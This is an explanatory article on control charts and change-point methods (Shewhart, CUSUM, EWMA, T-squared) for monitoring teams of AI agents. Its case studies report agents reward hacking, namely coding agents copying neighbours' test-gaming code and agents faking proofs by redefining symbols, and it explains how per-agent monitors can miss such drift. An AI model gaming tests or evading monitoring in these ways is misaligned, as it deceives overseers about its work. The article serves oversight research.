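# Change-point detection and control charts for monitoring groups of AI agents

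## What does it mean to monitor a group of AI agents for change?

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics for finding when a stream of measurements starts to come from a different distribution. Its oldest tool is the control chart, a plot of a statistic over time with limits drawn around its usual values. A point outside the limits counts as an alarm. Factories have used control charts for about a century, but their use on groups of AI agents is much newer. Companies now run agents in teams whose members read each other's messages and build on each other's work, and the people responsible for a team want to know when its behavior changes.

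### A case: cheating that spread between neighbours

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 coding agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could respond honestly by failing the test or reporting it, or cheat by writing code that deliberately produced the wrong answer.

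Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on the same language model. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted correct code, and the other 191 were unscripted. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had passed. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of unscripted agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or from roughly 21 to 57 agents per network.

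Monitoring the model itself would have revealed nothing, because its weights never changed. Testing agents in isolation would have revealed little cheating, since 7% of agents cheated when working alone, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256 with no teammates' work to look at. The monitor had to examine the submissions and recognise cheats. Vaid wrote a program that flagged suspicious code, then had language models that were not told the experimental condition read every flagged submission and a random tenth of the others. In the first experiment, 78% of the program's flags were correct, and after a revision more than 99% were. An operator without such a detector could have charted the share of submissions that passed their tests, which here would have risen with the cheating because only cheats could pass.

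The monitor also had to check the group at the right time. Cheating was already at 11% after one round, with three left. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule, so an audit at that point would have found no cheating.

Telling whether the cheating was spreading or many agents were discovering it separately would also have required a record of who saw whose code. The gap between 44% and 2% appears only when someone joins that record to the submissions. Even then, the cause would have remained partly uncertain, because in a side experiment, agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated in 14% of cases without seeing any cheating.

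### The vocabulary, on a small stream of numbers

The agents in these networks are learned agents, meaning systems whose behaviour comes from training. The term covers two different kinds of system. A reinforcement-learning agent follows a policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pair of these agents. A "speaker" sees the colour of the goal and sends a message; a "listener" sees the possible goals and the message, and moves. Both receive the same reward, so they have to develop a shared code. Reinforcement-learning agents keep changing throughout training. A language-model agent is a program built around a model like GPT or Claude, often with tools and a memory. Its behaviour can shift in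 an afternoon because of what it reads, as it did in Vaid's networks, even though its weights may stay fixed for months.

Joint behaviour is how the agents act together, including the dependence between their actions, which no agent's record shows alone.

Suppose an operator runs a team of agents that answer customer requests, and counts each hour how many requests the agents hand back and forth more than three times. The first ten counts are 4, 6, 5, 5, 3, 6, 4, 5, 7 and 5. They average 5 and none exceeds 7. This description of normal behaviour is the baseline. The process is in control while new counts come from the same distribution, and out of control once they come from a different one. The change point is the unknown time when the distribution switches. The operator sets an alarm for any count of 9 or more.

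The next ten counts are 5, 7, 4, 5, 8, 7, 6, 8, 9 and 8. Because the example is invented, we can set the change point at hour 15, when the first 8 appears. A real operator would not know this. The count first reaches 9 in hour 19, so the detection delay, the number of observations between the change point and the first alarm after it, is 4. If the operator had set the limit at 7, the chart would have raised a false alarm in hour 12, before anything had changed. A limit of 8 would have detected the change in hour 15 with no false alarms in these ten counts, but the operator could not have known that in advance.

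An operator can learn little from one stream about how often false alarms will come, so statisticians use the in-control average run length, ARL0. This is the expected number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed. If an ordinary hour has a 1 in 200 chance of reaching the limit, independently of other hours, ARL0 is 200 hours, and the operator can expect a false alarm about every eight days. If a lower limit raises the chance to 1 in 10, false alarms come about every ten hours.

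Lower limits shorten the delay in detecting a change but cause more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) treats this trade-off as the field's central problem and illustrates it with a shift too small to see on a plot. The readings have a standard deviation of 1, and their average moves from 0 to 0.1 at reading 500. The paper uses CUSUM, a chart that accumulates small deviations, whereas a simple chart judges each reading by itself. At one threshold, CUSUM caught the shift 60 readings after it happened. At half that threshold, it would have caught the shift sooner, but it also raised a false alarm at reading 112.

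A process can be out of control even when every point is inside the limits. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US standards agency, explains that points within the limits can still form a pattern that needs explaining. In the invented stream, for example, every count from hour 15 on is above the old average of 5, but none reaches the limit until four hours later.

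A process that is "in control" can still vary. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Walter Shewhart (1931) called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary. He asked readers to write the letter *a* repeatedly and try to make the copies identical. Nobody can, but each person's letters vary within a certain range that differs recognisably from another person's. Shewhart's definition suits language-model agents quite well, since the same prompt often produces different answers on different runs.

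### Estimate first, then watch

Every chart involves two phases. In Phase I, someone calculates the baseline and limits using data from a period they believe to be normal. In Phase II, they compare new data with those limits as it arrives. *Control chart*, an explainer from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), describes the same sequence, in which the user draws the lines from historical data and then compares current data with them. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses "Phase II" for the real-time part. In the invented example, Phase I was the first ten hours.

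Ten hours is far too short in practice, but a more serious weakness of Phase I is that the operator has to assume the period was normal. In another experiment, Vaid put agents in teams of 4 and 16 and told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work, 133 of 408 agents cheated. An operator who used that round as the baseline would have set 33% as the normal cheating rate, and the chart would have given no alarm as long as the rate held.

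The operator must also decide how long a baseline stays valid. The operator estimates a fixed baseline once and keeps it, while the monitor continually re-estimates an adaptive baseline from a window of recent data. Choosing between them is often easy for a machine that stamps out identical parts, but it is not easy for agents that learn.

### What there is to chart

A control chart tracks numbers, but agents mostly produce text and actions. Yao Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes reducing each completed interaction (the prompt, the response, and any feedback from users or tools) to a score for some property of interest, and monitoring the sequence of scores. No single score serves every purpose, and researchers have tried several sources of scores.

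Team reward is the easiest measure to collect, at least for reinforcement-learning agents, because training already produces it. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva charted the total reward that their speaker and listener earned in each 25-step episode. Many kinds of trouble reduce reward, so tracking it can catch a range of problems, though it can miss some. Halfway through training, the researchers changed the colours that marked the possible goals. This disturbed the pair's code, but average reward differed only subtly from that of undisturbed runs.

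A monitor can instead measure how probable each action was. A trained agent tends to follow one action with another in a fairly regular way. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) detects attacks on agents that play video games by measuring how far the pattern of successive actions lies from the usual one. The detector caught all five attacks without error in Pong but did worse in Freeway, where the agent under attack switched actions less often. These tests used single agents, and an attacker who interferes only occasionally can evade the detector.

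Language-model agents can be monitored more directly by questioning them. In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2025) ask every agent a fixed set of questions several times at each point in time. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the method averages the repeats. It then places the agents on a low-dimensional map, with agents that answer alike close together. A change in the group appears as movement on the map. The method needs no access to an agent's internals, but it can detect only changes that affect answers to the chosen questions.

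Tool calls and errors are usually in the logs already. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated an agent that at first chose safe tools 75% of the time, borderline ones 20% and risky ones 5%. Over 200 steps, the simulation shifted this mix to 15% safe, 75% borderline and 10% risky. Every call was permitted, so the system that enforced the rules never reacted. A measure of distance from the original mix crossed its threshold about 126 steps after the drift began. A script chose the tools in place of a real language model, so the result shows that the signal can exist but is weaker evidence of how noisy it would be in practice.

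Finally, a monitor can track which agents communicate with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm in which undesired behaviour seems to have spread through a message board that the agents used. The foundation cautions that the board may not have caused the behaviour, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Either way, an agent's first visit to the board was worth noticing.

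### Why each agent can look normal

It would be simpler to give every agent its own chart and skip the group. This fails in at least two ways.

The first is that a shift can be too small to notice in any one record. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service fleet in which separate systems monitor separate groups of agents. Among the technical specialists, the share of cases escalated to a senior rises by one percentage point in a week. That is 1.3 standard deviations, below the alarm threshold of 2, so the local monitor raises no alarm. If nine such groups all drift by 1.3 standard deviations in the same direction, and their ordinary fluctuations are independent, the standard deviation of their average is a third of that of a single group. The average then lies 3.9 standard deviations from its baseline, which would trigger a clear alarm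 in a monitor of the whole fleet.

The other failure is worse because examining the individual records more carefully can't fix it. Two agents might review every proposed change to a piece of software, each wrongly approving 10% of the faulty changes. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of faulty changes get past both. If the second reviewer then starts copying the first one's verdicts, each still approves 10% of faulty changes, so each agent's own chart stays flat, but 10% of faulty changes now get past both. Only the dependence between the two reviewers has changed, so a monitor has to measure them together to detect it.

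Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that interactions between agents can produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning the agents one at a time. Their essay offers no measurements, but the reviewers show that the claim can be true under ordinary conditions.

### From the factory to the swarm

The control chart began with telephone equipment. NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?* dates it to 16 May 1924, when Shewhart, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, sketched one in a memorandum. His book followed in 1931. A Shewhart chart judges each new point by itself and ignores earlier points. E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 to make use of them, and Xie and colleagues note that its strong optimality properties were proved only later. Charts for groups of AI agents are very recent. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and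 Duderstadt (2026) proposed what they believe to be the first that adapt to the agents' natural drift.

### Detecting a change and judging it

In Shewhart's factory, every part should meet a standard, and a result outside the limits means that the routine has broken down. But a group of agents seldom has such a standard, and much of the change in it is welcome. Yao Xie separates the question "Is this answer good?" from "Has the system's behavior changed?", and a control chart addresses only the second.

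A control chart can detect a change without showing whether it is good or bad. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm that was writing mathematical proofs for an automatic checker. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent proofs. Before one in the afternoon, the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A chart of accepted proofs would probably have raised an alarm, but anyone who saw only the chart could have mistaken the change for success. In some of Vaid's networks, honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, and cheating stood at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% where they stayed silent. A chart of message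 traffic might well have raised an alarm at the warnings, even though they were a welcome change.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the agents changed or their surroundings did. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva created one of their change points by redefining which goal earned the reward, which made the agents' old habits wrong even though the agents themselves hadn't changed. They therefore separate detection from adaptation. A detection is a signal to treat past experience with caution, and deciding how to respond is a separate step. NIST similarly advises factory engineers to investigate the cause when a point falls outside the limits. For language-model systems, Yao Xie lists recalibration, an audit, human review and suspending a feature among the possible responses to an alarm, but someone has to find out what changed before choosing among them.

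## How do Shewhart charts and CUSUM detect a shift, and how fast?

A Shewhart chart usually has limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline mean. In the customer-request example, the ten baseline counts average 5 and have a standard deviation of 1.15, so the upper limit is 5 + 3 × 1.15, or about 8.5. The alarm is therefore at 9, the lowest count above that limit.

If the readings follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, 0.27% of them fall outside these limits. If they are also independent, ARL0 is 1/0.0027, or about 370 readings. If the mean then rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new mean, so the chance of an alarm rises to 2.28% per reading and the expected wait falls to 44 readings. With hourly readings, this chart would raise a false alarm about every 15 days and take nearly two days, on average, to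 detect the shift.

For a shift of δ standard deviations, the same reasoning gives

ARL = 1 / [Φ(δ − 3) + Φ(−δ − 3)],

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal reading falls below z. Individual waits vary widely around this average. In any 100 readings, the chart has a 24% chance of at least one false alarm, and one time in ten a shift of one standard deviation goes unnoticed for more than 100 readings.

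### Adding up small deviations

Where a Shewhart chart judges each reading by itself, CUSUM keeps a running total. Write xₜ for the distance of reading t from the baseline mean, in standard deviations. Then

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0,

and the chart raises an alarm when S reaches the threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k at every step pulls the total down while the process is in control. The reset at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that a later shift would have to make good before it showed. A second total, with the sign of x reversed, detects decreases, and the two together make a two-sided CUSUM.

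Here is the upper total for the second ten hours of the customer-request example, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The change point is hour 15.

| Hour | Count | xₜ | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 7 | 1.73 | 1.23 |
| 13 | 4 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 8 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| 16 | 7 | 1.73 | 3.33 |
| 17 | 6 | 0.87 | 3.70 |
| 18 | 8 | 2.60 | 5.79 (alarm) |
| 19 | 9 | 3.46 | 8.76 |
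| 20 | 8 | 2.60 | 10.86 |

The CUSUM alarm comes in hour 18, an hour before the Shewhart chart's. The CUSUM total also shows roughly when the change happened and how large it was. The total was last at zero in hour 14, which suggests the change began in hour 15, and the four counts from hours 15 to 18 average 7.25.

The dating is not always so accurate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through 15 simulated readings with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean that rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth reading. All of them stay within the three-sigma limits. The CUSUM total reaches 4.98 at reading 11, just below the threshold, and crosses it at reading 12. But the total had been above zero since reading 2, so the same method would date the change six readings too early. It also underestimates the new mean, at 55.2.

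### Where the allowance comes from

CUSUM is really a running comparison of two hypotheses. Let f₀ be the probability density of the readings before the change and f₁ the density after it. The log-likelihood ratio, log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], is positive for readings that are more probable after the change and negative for readings that are more probable before it. The general form of CUSUM adds these ratios up:

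Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)]).

For normally distributed readings whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2, which simplifies to δ(x − δ/2). Dividing by δ leaves x − δ/2, which is the step in the simple formula with k equal to half the shift the operator most wants to catch. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows that Wₜ is also the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible change points up to now, so a single running total covers every date the change might have begun.

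The general form also works for yes-or-no data, such as whether a submission cheats. Mousavi and Reynolds give the steps for factory defects in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*. If p₀ is the usual rate and p₁ the rate to detect, each defect adds log(p₁/p₀) and each good item adds log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], which is negative. Suppose 1% of submissions usually cheat and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2.5%. Each cheating submission then adds 0.92 to the total and each honest one subtracts 0.015, so about 60 honest submissions cancel one that cheats.

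Machine-learning engineers often use the Page-Hinkley test to detect concept drift, a change in the data that a deployed model faces. The test adds up deviations minus an allowance, without resetting the sum, and raises an alarm when the sum rises more than a threshold above its lowest value so far. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that this is mathematically equivalent to CUSUM.

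The two fields set the baseline differently, however. Quality engineers use a target or a Phase I estimate, while work on concept drift mostly uses the average of all readings so far, including the newest. After a shift, that average moves toward the new level, which shrinks the deviations that the test adds up. Franck and colleagues think it more reasonable to leave out the newest reading. They also find little discussion of the process's ordinary variation in the drift literature, and without an estimate of that variation, nobody can work out the ARL0 for a given threshold.

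### The moving average as a compromise

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, mixes each new reading with the previous value of the chart:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, starting from z₀ = 0.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a reading from m steps ago has weight λ(1 − λ)ᵐ. Setting λ to 1 gives a Shewhart chart, and a small λ gives a chart close to CUSUM. After many readings, the standard deviation of z is √(λ/(2 − λ)), which is one third for λ = 0.2. The limits are L standard deviations of z from zero, and they are narrower for the first few readings because z varies less at the start.

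With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the EWMA also signals in hour 18 of the customer-request example. On the textbook's 15 readings, it signals at reading 10, two readings before CUSUM.

### Comparing the delays

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives average run lengths under ideal conditions, with independent normal readings and an exactly known baseline. All the charts are two-sided, and the CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. The top row shows ARL0 and the other rows show ARL1. ARL1 includes the first shifted reading, so it is one more than the detection delay.

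| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.40 | 465.44 | 465.48 | 370.37 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 | 40.36 | 58.45 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 | 10.36 | 12.71 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.01 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.69 | 1.46 | 1.10 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, CUSUM is about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. For shifts of three standard deviations or more, the Shewhart chart is faster because a single reading is often enough to trigger it, whereas a CUSUM total at zero needs a reading of 5.5 standard deviations to reach the threshold in one step. A Shewhart chart is therefore better for detecting an overnight model update that makes agents refuse half their requests, while CUSUM is better for detecting a slow decline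 in the quality of their answers.

Many engineers therefore run both charts, which raises the false-alarm rate. The combined rate can be as high as 1/370 + 1/465, which corresponds to an ARL0 of about 206.

An operator can make CUSUM even faster just after a restart by starting the total at h/2 instead of zero. For a one-standard-deviation shift that is already present, this reduces the ARL1 from 10.4 to 6.35, while ARL0 falls only from 465 to 430. This would help an operator who has just repaired a team of agents find out quickly whether the repair failed.

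An approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985 lets anyone compute such figures with a pocket calculator. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it for its simplicity. For a one-sided CUSUM,

ARL ≈ [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166.

When Δ is zero, the formula becomes b². With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166. If there is no shift, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives 938. A two-sided chart has two totals that can each raise a false alarm, so its ARL0 is half that, 469, compared with the exact value of 465. For a shift of one standard deviation, Δ is 0.5 and the formula gives 10.3, compared with the exact value of 10.4.

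### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page designed CUSUM to be practical, and in 1971 Gary Lorden defined a precise sense in which it is the best possible chart. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reports that much of Lorden's early work on change points came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Lorden considered every alarm rule that uses only the readings available so far and whose ARL0 is at least some chosen number γ. Among these rules, the problem is to find the one with the smallest worst-case average delay. In symbols, it is to minimise

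supₙ ess sup Eₙ[(τ − n)⁺ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁].

Here τ is the time of the alarm, n is the change point, and Eₙ is the expected value when the change happens at n. The superscript plus means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. The inner "ess sup" takes the longest expected delay over all possible past readings, ignoring pasts of probability zero, and the outer "sup" takes the longest over all change points. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes the result as the longest average delay, guaranteed regardless of the readings before the change.

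Lorden showed that CUSUM in its likelihood-ratio form is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the smallest possible delay approaches 1 as γ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal for finite γ, provided the threshold makes ARL0 equal to γ. Both proofs assume that readings are independent, that they follow f₀ before the change and f₁ after it, and that both densities are known. They need no assumption about when a change is likely.

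CUSUM is slowest to detect a shift that arrives when the total is at zero, since any higher total is closer to the alarm threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee use this fact to show that the worst-case delay equals the average delay of a freshly started chart. The 10 readings in the table are therefore a worst-case average, and a shift that arrives while the total is above zero will usually lead to an alarm sooner.

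The theorem applies to a one-sided chart built for a shift of a particular size, and it doesn't guarantee that the chart is best for shifts of other sizes. The worst-case criterion is also open to question. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder one that averages the delay over pasts in which no alarm occurred before the shift. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a rival method, comes within a constant of the shortest possible delay under Pollak's criterion when false alarms are rare.

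### Why rarer false alarms cost little delay

The theory also relates delay to ARL0. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, is the expected value of log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)] when x comes from f₁. It measures how different the two distributions are, and it is also the average amount each reading adds to the CUSUM total after the change. The total therefore needs about b/D readings to reach a threshold b.

Before the change, the average step is negative, and the total can reach b only through a run of misleading readings. The chance that a likelihood ratio ever climbs to eᵇ when f₀ is true is at most e⁻ᵇ. On average, then, the total has to start afresh from zero at least eᵇ times before a false alarm, so ARL0 is at least eᵇ. An operator who wants an ARL0 of γ needs a threshold no higher than log γ, and the delay is roughly

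log γ / D.

For a normal mean that shifts by δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. With δ = 1, D is 0.5, so making false alarms ten times rarer should add about ln(10)/0.5, or 4.6 readings, to the detection delay. Siegmund's approximation gives the same increase. Raising h from 5 to 7.3 makes ARL0 about ten times longer and raises ARL1 from 10.3 to 14.9.

Small shifts take many more readings to detect. With δ = 0.1, D is only 0.005, and the same tenfold improvement adds about 460 readings to the detection delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot one run in which a Bayesian method related to CUSUM took about 500 readings to detect a shift of this size.

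If the share of Vaid's agents that cheat rises from 7%, the rate among agents working alone, to 30%, the rate in the networks without warnings, D is 0.24 per submission. By the formula, a chart with an ARL0 of 1,000 submissions would then detect the rise after about 29 submissions, a fraction of what one network produces in a round. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take more than 3,000 submissions. Both figures assume that submissions are independent, but Vaid's agents were reading their neighbours' code.

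### When readings depend on each other

Readings from agents are normally autocorrelated, meaning that each reading is correlated with earlier ones in the same stream. Yao Xie notes that users adapt to earlier responses and tools create feedback loops, so each prompt may depend on the whole history. The relevant change is then a change in the score's distribution given its past, which the simple model of independent readings doesn't describe.

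Mousavi and Reynolds calculated the effect of correlation on yes-or-no data. In their model, 1% of items are defective in the long run, but a defect is more likely right after another defect. At a correlation of 0.1 between consecutive items, the chance of a defect is 10.9% after a defect and 0.9% after a good item. The table shows the average number of items until a false alarm. The Shewhart chart counts defects in batches of 100, and the CUSUM is designed to detect a rise in the defect rate to 2.5%.

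| Correlation between successive items | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,135 | 29,249 |
| 0.1 | 11,200 | 12,661 |
| 0.2 | 6,000 | 6,988 |
| 0.5 | 1,925 | 2,271 |

A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice, but it more than doubles the rate of false alarms. At 0.5, CUSUM raises nearly 13 times as many false alarms as intended. The defects arrive in clusters, which look just like the start of a real increase. Copied cheating would probably cluster in the same way.

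Results for continuous measurements are more mixed. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) finds that correlation can significantly affect both charts, whereas *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* finds the EWMA's ability to detect shifts "quite robust". The findings may be compatible, because a chart can keep detecting real shifts while raising more false alarms.

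The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold until ARL0 returns to its intended value, which delays detection. Mousavi and Reynolds get better results with a CUSUM whose likelihood ratios account for the dependence between readings, but the operator then has to estimate the correlation as well as the defect rate. The operator can also space readings far enough apart to be nearly independent, though this discards data.

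The standard remedy for autocorrelation in continuous data is to fit a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and chart the residuals, the differences between the readings and the predictions. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the usual thresholds apply. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) explains how this weakens the signal of a shift. In the simplest model, each reading's deviation from the mean is φ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. When the mean shifts, the first residual includes the whole shift. Each later prediction already includes part of the shift, so each later residual includes only a fraction 1 − φ of it.

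When φ = 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation in the readings raises the mean of the later residuals by only 0.58 of the residuals' standard deviation. By Siegmund's approximation, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 then takes up to about 28 readings to detect the shift, compared with 10 for independent data.

To detect a shift, Larsen and colleagues propose searching a moving window for one large residual followed by smaller ones. In simulations with φ between −0.95 and 0.95, their method performed about as well as a CUSUM of residuals when both were properly tuned, and it was more likely to identify the correct change point.

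### When the baseline is an estimate

The ARL figures above also assume that the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation. In practice, these are estimated in Phase I, and an error in them acts like a small permanent shift. With the ten baseline hours in the customer-request example, the standard error of the mean is about 0.32 standard deviations. By Siegmund's approximation, an error of that size reduces ARL0 from 469 to about 94. With 50 baseline readings, an error of one standard error still reduces it to about 277.

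Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated CUSUM charts designed to run for an average of 100 readings before a false alarm (an ARL0 of 100). When the mean and standard deviation were estimated from 50 baseline readings, only about half the charts had a true ARL0 of at least 100, and more than a fifth had one below 50. Even with 1,000 baseline readings and a known standard deviation, estimation error had a substantial effect.

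*Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (Jones, Champ and Rigdon, 2001) found that estimating the parameters can make false alarms substantially more frequent while also making the EWMA chart less sensitive to real changes.

A longer baseline is the obvious remedy. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, say it needs many hundreds of readings. At one reading an hour, 500 readings take three weeks, and the agents may well get a new model or new tools in that time. Autocorrelated readings require an even longer baseline. With φ = 0.5, 300 readings estimate the mean about as precisely as 100 independent ones.

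Gandy and Kvaløy instead raise the threshold to allow for the uncertainty. Their method draws many artificial samples from the baseline data, recalculates the chart for each, and measures how much the required threshold varies. It then sets the threshold so that about 90% of charts built this way will reach the intended ARL0. In their simulations, this lengthened delays only slightly. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies the method to an EWMA with 100 baseline readings, which raises L from 2.938 to 3.384. The method can still set the wrong threshold if the artificial samples come from a normal distribution and the real data are strongly skewed. Resampling the baseline readings avoids most of this problem.

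A self-starting CUSUM needs almost no Phase I. It compares each reading with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier readings and converts the result to a value that follows the standard normal distribution exactly. Lombard and Hawkins show that its ARL0 is then the same as with a known baseline, even though monitoring can begin after as few as three readings. Their result requires normal data and fresh warm-up readings after every alarm. A shift soon after the start is harder to detect, because the shifted readings enter the running mean and standard deviation before the CUSUM total has had time to build up.

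Statisticians disagree about whether this solves the problem. Critics of the self-starting chart object that two operators with different early readings will have different false-alarm rates. Lombard and Hawkins reply that an operator who collects new warm-up readings after each alarm will have the correct false-alarm rate on average over many starts.

How the dispute should be settled depends on what the operator does after an alarm. An operator who estimates one baseline and keeps it for months gets whatever ARL0 that baseline gives, so an average over other possible baselines is of little use. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) therefore says that any performance guarantee should state the Phase I sample size and the probability that the guarantee holds.

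### When nobody knows what the change will look like

The optimality theorems assume a known f₁, but an operator can seldom specify in advance how a group of agents will go wrong. A wrong guess at f₁ lengthens the detection delay but causes no extra false alarms, since ARL0 depends only on the in-control data and the chart's settings.

A CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 is tuned to catch a shift of one standard deviation. If the real shift is a quarter of that, the average step is still negative after the change, and the chart needs about 140 readings to detect it, by Siegmund's approximation. Retuning the chart for the smaller shift, with k = 0.125 and h = 12.9, keeps ARL0 about the same and cuts the wait to 81 readings. The retuned chart takes 15 readings to catch a one-standard-deviation shift, up from 10. Because this loss is modest, an operator who is unsure of the shift's size does better to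 tune the CUSUM for a fairly small shift and use a Shewhart chart to catch large ones.

Being wrong about the kind of change is worse. If a team that used to hand back about five requests an hour starts to swing between one and nine, the mean stays the same, so a chart of the mean may show little. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulates 15 readings with an unchanged mean and a standard deviation that has risen by half, and an ordinary EWMA raises no alarm.

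The textbook's solution is a second chart, which tracks (√|xₜ| − 0.822)/0.349. This quantity averages zero while the process is in control and rises when the readings spread out. An EWMA of it raised an alarm at the second of the 15 readings. With an ARL0 of about 251, a CUSUM of the same quantity takes an average of 19 readings to detect a 50% increase in standard deviation, compared with 103 for a Shewhart chart. An operator who wants to detect both kinds of change has to run both charts and accept the false alarms of both.

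## How can one chart watch many agents at once?

False alarms add up when each agent has its own chart. If 100 independent agents each have a Shewhart chart with an ARL0 of 370 readings, at least one chart will raise a false alarm about every four readings. Wider limits reduce the false alarms but slow detection, and they don't reveal changes in how the agents depend on each other. Multivariate charts reduce the whole group's readings to one number and compare it with one limit.

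### Distance from the usual pattern

Harold Hotelling's T-squared, from 1947, measures how far several variables together lie from their baseline, given their correlations. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) calls it the most commonly used multivariate chart. Write x for the list of current readings, one per agent, and μ for the list of baseline means. The covariance matrix Σ holds each agent's variance and the covariance of each pair. Then

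T² = (x − μ)′ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For a single agent, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, and for independent agents it is the sum of those squares. When agents are correlated, a deviation counts for more if it breaks their usual pattern.

Suppose two agents answer the same requests, and the operator charts the length of their answers. Each agent's readings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9 because hard requests get long answers from both. The formula then becomes

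T² = (x₁ + x₂)²/3.8 + (x₁ − x₂)²/0.2,

where 3.8 and 0.2 are the usual variances of the sum and the difference. If one agent moves up by one standard deviation and the other moves down by one, the sum is 0 and the difference is 2, so T² is 4/0.2, or 20. If both move up by one, T² is 4/3.8, or about 1.05.

With an ARL0 of 200, the limit for two agents is 10.6. The chart has a 91% chance of detecting the opposite shifts on the first reading, but takes about 40 readings on average to detect the shared one. The difference between these agents has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a difference of 2 is very unlikely without a shift, whereas their sum has a standard deviation of 1.95, so a sum of 2 could come from one hard request. Even a chart of the sum alone would take about 27 readings to detect the shared shift. Separate charts can't distinguish the two cases, since each agent has moved by one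 standard deviation in both.

### Multivariate charts with memory

The T² chart judges each set of readings by itself, so it is slow to detect small shifts, just like a Shewhart chart. In 1988, R. B. Crosier extended CUSUM to several variables by accumulating a list of deviations, S, with one entry per variable. With x now measured from the baseline means, the steps are

Cₜ = √[(Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ)′ Σ⁻¹ (Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ)],

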